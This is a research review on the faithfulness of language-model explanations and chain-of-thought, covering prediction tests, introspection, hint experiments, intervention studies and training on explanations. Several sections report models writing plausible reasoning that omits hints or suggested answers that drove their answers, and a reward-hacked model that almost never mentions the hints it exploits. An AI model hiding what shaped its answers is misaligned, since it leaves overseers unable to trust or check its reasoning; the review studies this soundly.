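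The results varied more between datasets than between most of the models. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%.

Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. The researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%.

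### Misleading explanations

In one dilemma, the car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. That explanation would have led a reader to expect the same choice when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation. Each model answered each question only once, so the results may partly be due to chance, but a preference for sparing women fits all four answers.

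In one example from the census data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000, and it gave her occupation as the main reason. It changed its answer for a black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, though the example can't show which of the two changed the answer.

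Such cases were not typical of the misleading explanations for the census data. Changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information, rather than concealing social bias.

The label "highly misleading" is slightly too strong for some of these explanations. An explanation gets this label if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, but they might have been wrong without it too, in which case it didn't necessarily mislead them.

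### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

An explanation can help with prediction even if its author has no access to the decision process. Psychologists have long debated whether people have this access to their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain their behaviour by relying on general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. They argued that these explanations are correct only when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible.

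In one of the studies they review, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat, which sped up before electric shocks but not when they saw pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats. But when asked, they did not report being less afraid. In another study, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, and then said that they had held the new opinion a week earlier.

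*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts this pessimistic conclusion with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports are a rich source of data about thinking when researchers combine them with other evidence. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people's explanations are sometimes right, but denied that this comes from direct access to their own thought processes.

A language model could likewise explain its answers from general knowledge. Its training data includes a lot of text about why employees leave their jobs, so it can name a likely reason without any information about its own decision. If that were all it did, another capable model's explanation should be just as useful for predicting the first model's behaviour.

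Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, NSG averaged 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points held even when the other model was generally stronger. It was smallest for the Gemma models, the only ones that don't reason before answering. For the others, some of the advantage may come from the models' access to their own reasoning text.

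In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and education. The paired employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. As their explanations suggested, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

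Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. But the replacement explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model they were used to predict. An outsider who had seen thousands of that model's answers might have explained it better. The advantage could also arise without any access to the decision. For example, if a model has learned to associate short service with leaving, that association may influence both its answer and its explanation.

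In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict facts about its own output, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, and trained another model to predict the same facts about the first model's output. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own output better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, with an accuracy advantage of 17%, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. When the researchers trained models to behave differently, the models' predictions about themselves changed to match.

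This is better evidence of privileged access, but of a limited kind. Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Even after training, they did poorly when the question was about a long output, such as a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then report a property of that answer. It could do this without knowing why it would give that answer, just as people can predict which dish they would order without knowing why they prefer it.

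Mayne and colleagues also cite Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) in support of privileged access. But an earlier paper by Mayne and others, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), found that models were unreliable when asked how an input would have to differ for their answer to change. These findings are compatible because a model can predict its answer to a particular question by going through its usual steps, but those steps don't show which changes to the input would change the answer.

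Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can introspect at all because, they argue, a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about that process. Binder and colleagues' results are evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but they don't show that a model can observe how it reaches an answer.

### From predicting answers to describing reasons

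In each of the five families, another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain from a model's own explanation. The other model was not reporting on the decision in question, so most of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge. The explanations can still be accurate. If several models predict that an employee will leave, and all base this on her having joined recently, any of them can write an explanation that is accurate for the others. But that accuracy depends on the models having similar reasons, so readers cannot rely on it when a model has an unusual reason.

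The gain may also come partly from the explanations' arguments for the original answer. Without explanations, predictors too often predicted that the second answer would differ from the first. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. Mayne and colleagues say the explanations correct a bias in the predictors. However, any firm argument for the first answer might make a predictor less likely to predict a change, even if the argument doesn't describe the model's criteria.

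This effect could account for the whole gain. With explanations, gpt-oss-20b's overall accuracy rose by 10.9 points, while its rate of wrongly predicted changes fell by 17.2 points. If the models kept their answer in about 63% of pairs, that fall would produce the entire rise in accuracy (0.634 × 17.2 ≈ 10.9), and the explanations would have been no help, on average, in the pairs where the answer changed. If the models kept their answer more often than that, explanations made predictions worse for the pairs where it changed. Researchers could settle this by reporting NSG separately for pairs where the answer changed and pairs where it didn't.

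An unfaithful explanation, one that names the wrong reason, can still help readers predict a model's answers correctly. Suppose the grebe classifier responds to water, but its explanation mentions red eyes. Nearly all photographs of grebes show them on water, so a reader who looks for red eyes will usually predict the label correctly. The reader will be wrong about a grebe on land, but this error would barely affect the results of a test with few such photographs. Features that normally occur together also do so in realistic test cases, so they may not reveal which feature the model uses.

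An explanation can also be true without helping anyone predict the model's answers. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. That may have been true, but it would earn no credit because it would not help predict the next answer. Checking whether the choice was arbitrary would require asking the model the same question many times. In a more extreme example from Chen and colleagues, a complete list of a model's weights describes its computation perfectly, but nobody could predict an answer by reading it.

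Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is right for oversight, but too strict for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers in ordinary cases similar to those tested. Oversight needs the stricter standard because NSG is an average, and can be high even if explanations fail whenever a model's reasons are unexpected. The models in these tests also had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how explanations would perform if a model were trying to do so.

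## Whether reasoning written before the answer produces the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can help produce it. For example, if the text states that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, the model can use this result instead of computing it internally.

A model may have effectively settled on an answer before it starts writing its reasoning, in which case it would give the same answer after different reasoning or none. The reasoning could also determine the answer but omit why it reached that answer, for instance by arguing for an option without mentioning that the user had suggested it.

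Researchers look for the first problem by changing the reasoning and for the second by changing the question.

### Arguing for a suggested answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, altered multiple-choice prompts to favour one option. In some prompts, the answer to every solved example was "(A)". In others, the user suggested that a particular option was correct. The models chose the favoured option more often and wrote reasoning that supported it, without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion.

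*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) extended this from three kinds of bias to nine, using GPT-3.5. In one example, the model wrote that oil spills typically make nutrients less available, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it wrote that oil can break down and give plants more nutrients.

The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. The increase was 23 percentage points when the user suggested the option, and 52 points when a black square marked the right answers in the examples and a wrong option in the new question. They also read 1,040 responses that followed a bias. None mentioned the bias, except that GPT-3.5 acknowledged suggested answers and ready-made arguments for a wrong option in 4% of cases.

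A reader checking the logic would often have missed the bias. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 are less affected by some of these biases. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tried a version of the "(A)" test on medical questions with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The prompt contained three solved examples whose answer was always B. When B was wrong for the new question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but this is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because the position had almost no effect.

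The order of the options still matters in other tasks. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell original machine-learning research from a tampered version. They often picked the original when it came first but not when it came second. Even when Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were right in both orders, the length of their reasoning depended on the order. When the order decides the choice, a faithful explanation would have to mention the order.

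### Interfering with the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's written reasoning while keeping the question the same. They tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of Huhulians have at least four.

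The researchers interfered with such reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. This was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. (The correct 7.2% was slightly closer.)
- They replaced all of it with dots.
- They had another model reword it without seeing the question.

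For the first two, they calculated a score from how often the model's answer changed, averaged over the points where they intervened. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
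| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but fewer than 10% of those in the last three tests. On LogiQA, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning but accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so a model can rely on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

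Dots did not improve accuracy on any test, so the model was not just benefiting from the extra computation of producing more tokens. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that it did not help through information hidden in its exact wording. When reasoning helped this model, its content probably mattered.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models relied less on their reasoning, and models of every size relied on it less for easier sums. This is probably because a model depends on written steps when it can't do the task without them. If so, reasoning that models didn't need for easy science questions in 2023 could still be essential when a much stronger model attempts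 a much harder problem.

A model's prior confidence also seems to affect whether reasoning changes its answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning mostly left the answer unchanged on questions where the model already held a strong belief, but that unfaithfulness was more likely where its beliefs were weak. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Lanham and colleagues likewise accept that reasoning may be accurate even if the model had already settled on its answer.

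### Swapping in reasoning for another question

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tried to separate the influence of the question from that of the reasoning. They had GPT-4 alter each question and write reasoning for the altered version. They then gave models the original question with the new reasoning. For example, they paired the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan with reasoning about Poseidon and Neptune, who are both gods of the sea. The indirect effect is how far this swap reduces accuracy:

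indirect effect = accuracy with the original reasoning − accuracy with the swapped reasoning

On school mathematics problems, the effect was 56.3 points for ChatGPT but 21.0 for GPT-4. Overall, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. Paul and colleagues concluded that language models do not reliably use their intermediate steps.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because a model can reject bad reasoning that someone else put in its input and still rely on its own. A discussion of Neptune gives no reason to think that Poseidon resembles Vulcan, so a model that reasons from it correctly should keep its answer. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often identified the altered mathematical steps as wrong and wrote correct ones instead. A model may also correct one of Lanham and colleagues' inserted mistakes and return to its original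 answer.

Paul and colleagues found that for Llama 3 70B, the indirect effect fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step problems. This seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning matters more on harder problems. But the effect cannot be larger than the model's accuracy with the original reasoning, so if the model solved fewer of the longer problems, the effect could have shrunk even though the model relied on its reasoning just as much.

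### Counting admissions of a hint

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write much longer reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models' reasoning mentioned what influenced their answers more often than earlier models' reasoning did. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer in the metadata and information from an unethical source. When a hint changed the answer, they measured how often the reasoning mentioned the hint.

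Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main cause of the omissions. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

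Young repeated the main test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a successor to DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low figures from 2025 are not typical of all reasoning models, but these results don't show what proprietary models do in 2026.

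How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Even deciding whether a model has acknowledged a hint is difficult. When Young classified the same responses in three ways, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. These hints were among the least acknowledged in *Lie to Me*, at 53.9%, but the most openly acknowledged in Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which searched for keywords. A keyword search would count a sentence as an acknowledgment even if it mentions a professor's opinion only to disagree with it.

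The keyword study compared the models' reasoning with the answers they showed to users. Of 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, and 11.8% had them in neither. A user who sees only the answer would usually miss the influence. These figures do not establish Young's suggestion in *Lie to Me* that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A model can mention a hint without recognising its influence, and an answer may leave the hint out simply because it is short.

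### Opposite questions with the same answer

Hints are artificial, and a user may never write anything like them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning about ordinary questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model answered no and wrote that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. When they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it again answered no, but wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

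The model gives a plausible argument for each answer, but applying its first argument to the second question would have led it to answer "yes". It seems to have been biased towards "no" and then produced an argument to support that answer.

The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions about matters such as places and the release dates of films. They collected ten answers to each question from each model, and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

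- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
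| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it could use 64,000 tokens. With fewer tokens, it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with more, it invented reasons to say yes or no.

The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so the tiny differences between the best models may not be meaningful. The test also misses any bias that does not produce contradictory answers, so a model that favoured the right answer from the start and then argued for it would pass.

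It is also uncertain whether the conclusion came before the argument. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which might then produce a different answer. In the typical model, only the facts changed in 52% of unfaithful pairs, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's lean toward one answer was partly detectable in its internal values before it began to reason. They regard this as preliminary evidence that models often start from a biased conclusion.

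Researchers found another kind of unfaithful reasoning in difficult mathematics. One competition problem asks for which n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which did not work. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and correctly answered that only n = 1 works. Its reasoning contains no such examination, and when the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. The written steps don't support the conclusion, so something else must have contributed to it, although this is harmless for someone who only wants the right answer. Models with extended reasoning took such shortcuts less often.

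### Tracing an addition inside a model

All these tests infer a model's reasoning from its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for more direct evidence by tracing the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

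The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but according to the trace, the model used a different one. This one case is enough to show that a model can give a fluent, mathematically sound explanation that does not describe its own computation. It also fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their behaviour from general knowledge, since explanations of carrying the 1 must be common in training data. However, one trace cannot show how often this happens, and tracing gives only an approximate picture of the model.

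The model also explained its method after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps. The example is therefore good evidence against trusting explanations given after an answer, but much weaker evidence about chain of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, examined smaller models as they reasoned, using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate values into words. The prompt contained a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the researchers selected reasoning that never mentioned it. Words related to the hint, such as "professor", still ranked highly at certain points, including after "however" and at the start of numbered steps. The hint was apparently still represented in the model as it wrote, although this does not show that the hint changed the reasoning.

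### Unmentioned hints and useful steps

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A model's computation is spread across many internal values, and any readable account has to leave most of it out. They think many chains of thought that have been called unfaithful are only incomplete, and that their steps may still contribute to the answer.

Researchers have tested whether the written reasoning produces the answer by separating two effects of a hint on the probability of the answer it suggests. The direct effect is the change when they add the hint to the question but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when they keep the original question but replace the reasoning with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. For example, if the probability rises from 10% to 30% with the hint alone and from 10% to 40% with the new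 reasoning alone, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 30.

For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was sometimes larger than the indirect effect and sometimes smaller. When the hint was in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, so the model probably took the answer from there and then justified it. With black squares, the indirect effect was usually larger. Results for two larger models were more mixed. In Qwen3 32B, the reasoning that followed a metadata hint made the suggested answer less likely.

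Reasoning can help produce an answer while leaving out an important influence on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how an unmentioned hint might change how the model frames the question at the start, affect how it weighs the evidence at the end, or slightly bias many sentences. The paper proposes restarting the reasoning from different points to distinguish between these possibilities.

The written steps are then causally faithful to some extent, because the answer depends on them. But they leave out the professor's opinion that led the model to write them. If removing that opinion would reverse the answer, the omission is serious for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, however much the steps contributed to it.

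Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 responses. They take the increase with more responses as a sign that reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A user normally sees one response, which would usually not mention the hint.

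The researchers' language-model judge was also poor at recognising mentions of a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. When the researchers kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, their other tests still classified some of it as faithful.

### Training answers to depend on the reasoning

If answers don't depend enough on the written reasoning, developers can try to train a model to use it. Paul and colleagues built FRODO from two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other receives the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. For each training question, GPT-3 generated correct reasoning and an altered version that led to a different answer. The model that writes the reasoning learned to prefer the correct version.

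The second model learned by minimising a weighted sum of three losses. Here x is the question, r the correct reasoning and y the correct answer, while r′ is the altered reasoning and y′ the answer it supports:

- −log P(y | x, r), which rewards the correct answer after correct reasoning
- −log P(y′ | x, r′), which rewards the wrong answer after reasoning that supports it
- max(0, 1 − [score(x, r, y) − score(x, r′, y)]), which rewards a higher score for the correct answer after correct reasoning than after altered reasoning

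(The paper prints the third loss with the opposite sign inside it, which would teach the reverse of what the text describes.)

To see whether this worked, Paul and colleagues gave the trained models altered reasoning and measured how far accuracy fell. A larger fall means the answers depend more on the reasoning. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell 39.9 points for FRODO and 32.2 for a system with ordinary training on the same kind of reasoning. On QuaRel, it fell 31.2 and 29.2 points, respectively.

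FRODO improves causal faithfulness, but the reasoning could still be misleading. The second model also receives the question and can respond to it directly. A suggestion in the question might influence the first model, and the second would then faithfully follow a biased argument. Cheah and colleagues similarly distinguish FRODO from their own training, which rewards explanations for mentioning what influenced the answer.

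Splitting a question into smaller ones can also make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning, without any training. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model split questions this way and answered each part separately. When the researchers corrupted the resulting reasoning, the model changed its final answer more often than it did after ordinary chain of thought. A model that cannot see the main question while it answers a smaller one also has less opportunity to produce reasoning that supports an answer it was already likely to give.

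Chua and colleagues instead tried to make the model less susceptible to bias. They collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on normal prompts, added a user's suggested answer to the prompts, and trained the model to give the original reasoning anyway. After training, a suggested answer increased the model's choice of that option on new tasks by 3 points, down from 23. For eight biases that were not in the training data, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 after training on normal prompts alone. The model's reasoning became more faithful because biases affected its answers less, not because it mentioned them more often.

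It is not yet clear which measure of faithfulness developers should train for. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026, also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) trained three models to do better on different measures. Contextual measures change the text in the model's input, for example by replacing the reasoning with dots, and check whether the answer changes. Parametric measures do the same with the model's weights, for example by making it unlearn the information in one reasoning step.

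Training on parametric measures consistently improved results on both parametric and contextual measures. Training on contextual measures had uneven effects, and a gain on one measure did not always carry over to the others. Contextual training produced its gains by making answers more consistent with the reasoning, while parametric training did so by leading models to state more of the relevant facts. A higher score on one measure therefore does not establish that a model's reasoning has become more faithful in general.

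## Whether training on explanations makes models more accurate

Making a model rely on its reasoning does not by itself make its answers right. Developers also train models on explanations in the hope of raising accuracy directly. Explanations could do this in four ways:

- An explanation can be an extra target. The model learns to write it as well as the answer, and because the same weights produce both, practice at one may improve the other.
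- It can be extra input, which the model reads along with the question. But nobody has explained a new question in advance, so the text has to come from another model or from a similar training example.
- It can be an intermediate step, which the model writes before its answer and then draws on.
- It can pass on knowledge from a larger model that wrote it. This is distillation, and developers can combine it with any of the other uses.

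The e-SNLI model that predicted first and explained afterwards used explanations only as an extra training target, and its accuracy did not change. More successful systems often used explanations in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused their gains.

### Early results

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), who collected CoS-E, used explanations as extra input to a classifier. In *Explain Yourself!*, they trained a language model on the human explanations, had it explain each common-sense question without seeing the answer, and gave the classifier both the question and the generated explanation. They reported a 10% improvement over the best earlier result.

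However, the classifier may not have benefited from the reasons. Hase and colleagues found that most of the human explanations in CoS-E give away the answer. A model that imitates them will therefore often include its own guess in its explanation. The classifier can then copy that guess, in which case the gain comes from consulting a second model.

On SNLI, the improvement was much smaller. LIREx, a system by Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), generates explanations and passes only the relevant ones to a classifier. It reached 91.87% accuracy, 0.32 points above its baseline.

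In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2022) asked what properties explanation data needs to be helpful. They built an artificial task in which the explanation of one example contained information that also applied to others, so looking up the explanations of related training examples could help a model with a new one. The same approach brought no improvement on three existing datasets, as Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) note in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. Most human explanations in such datasets are about a single case. For example, an explanation that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed gives a model little help with a sentence about horses.

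Human explanations can also lower a model's accuracy. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) found that some did in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, which judged the explanations in five datasets by their effect on accuracy.

### Putting the explanation after the answer

If x is the question, y the answer and e₁, e₂, … the tokens of the explanation, a model that learns to answer first minimises this loss:

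L = −log p(y | x) − Σ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

The first term is the same as in training on answers alone. An explanation that comes after the answer can't change it, so a developer can save time by stopping the model once it has answered. If accuracy rises, learning to write explanations must have changed the weights that also produce the answer.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, used this to find out why distillation works. They gave the teacher, Mistral 7B, each question with its correct answer and had it write the reasoning. They then trained three much smaller students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, to give the answer alone, the reasoning and then the answer, or the answer and then the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, averaged over the three students. Its last four rows give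 the results when the researchers replaced the reasoning with something else.

| Text added to the answer in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning after the answer | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Scrambled reasoning before the answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Scrambled reasoning after the answer | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
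| 15 key tokens after the answer | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| 15 words similar to the answer, after it | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

Every student model was more accurate on every dataset when trained to give its reasoning after the answer rather than before it. Students that answered first did not need to reason before answering, so their gains came from training. Those that reasoned first also learned from the teacher's text, but then had to rely on their own reasoning, which a small model may not do well.

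The researchers also tested whether longer output alone improved accuracy. They trained GPT-2 to produce a fixed number of meaningless tokens before its answer. Accuracy rose as the number of tokens increased to about 11 and later fell, but it never matched the accuracy with real reasoning.

Next, they scrambled the words of the teacher's reasoning. One QuaRel question asks who could probably pitch a baseball faster, a nerd or a bodybuilder. The teacher's reasoning was that bodybuilders typically have more strength, and the scrambled version began "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater". Training students on scrambled reasoning worked nearly as well as training them on the original when the reasoning came after the answer. When it came before the answer, students got only a third of the questions right. Guessing would get about half right, since each question has two options, so the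 students must often have given no valid answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced most of the words before the answer with a placeholder, students wrote placeholders until they reached the length limit.

Finally, the researchers estimated how much each token of the reasoning contributed to the answer and kept the top 15, out of an average of 36. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Training on these tokens improved accuracy as much as training on the full text, even in scrambled order. When people chose the important words, average accuracy on QuaRel rose to 73.4%, about half the gain from the full text. Words chosen only because their meaning was similar to the answer's brought no gain.

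Students trained on scrambled words can't have improved by learning to follow an argument, because scrambled words don't contain one. They may have learned which concepts connect a question to its answer, such as strength in the baseball example. A gain in accuracy from training on explanations is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the reasons in them, and it doesn't show whether the model's own explanations are faithful. The published tables don't include how much the results varied between training runs, so small differences, such as the advantage of key tokens over full reasoning, may be due to chance.

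Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained a student model to produce answers and explanations as separate tasks. In use, it produced only answers. Alderete and colleagues report that a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained this way, did better than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion. But PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt, while the T5 model was trained on the task, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations.

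Training models to predict explanations has also helped outside language tasks. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why!*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to find the odd one out among several objects. Agents that received only a reward tended to rely on the features that were easiest to learn. Agents that also had to predict an explanation of why an object was the odd one out could learn the harder distinctions. They never received the explanation as input, so here too the benefit came from predicting it.

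### Reasons from the wrong question

Scrambling keeps the right words, so Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment can't show what happens when the words belong to another question. Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Fiddler AI, tested this with a 400-million-parameter model that classifies users' prompts as safe or unsafe. They gave a larger model, Ministral 3 8B, each training prompt with its correct label, and it wrote one sentence to justify the label. They then trained the small model to output a verdict followed by a sentence. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the average accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts.

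| Sentence after the verdict in training | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | – |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | none |
| A reason for any other prompt | 80.3% | 42% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 100% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but did not help, so length alone does not explain the gain. The right reason worked best, which suggests content matters. Surprisingly, reasons for unrelated prompts also seemed to help. The researchers note that the model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then had nothing more to learn from it. It could never fully predict the mismatched reasons, so they kept affecting its weights until training ended.

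However, the label-only model may not have been trained as well as it could have been. At half the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, its accuracy was 1.67 points higher, about the same as the gain from reasons for random prompts. The researchers did not retrain the models with reasons at this rate, so the true gains may be smaller. When they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the right reason added only 1.3 points, which they could not clearly distinguish from zero.

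### When explanations lower accuracy

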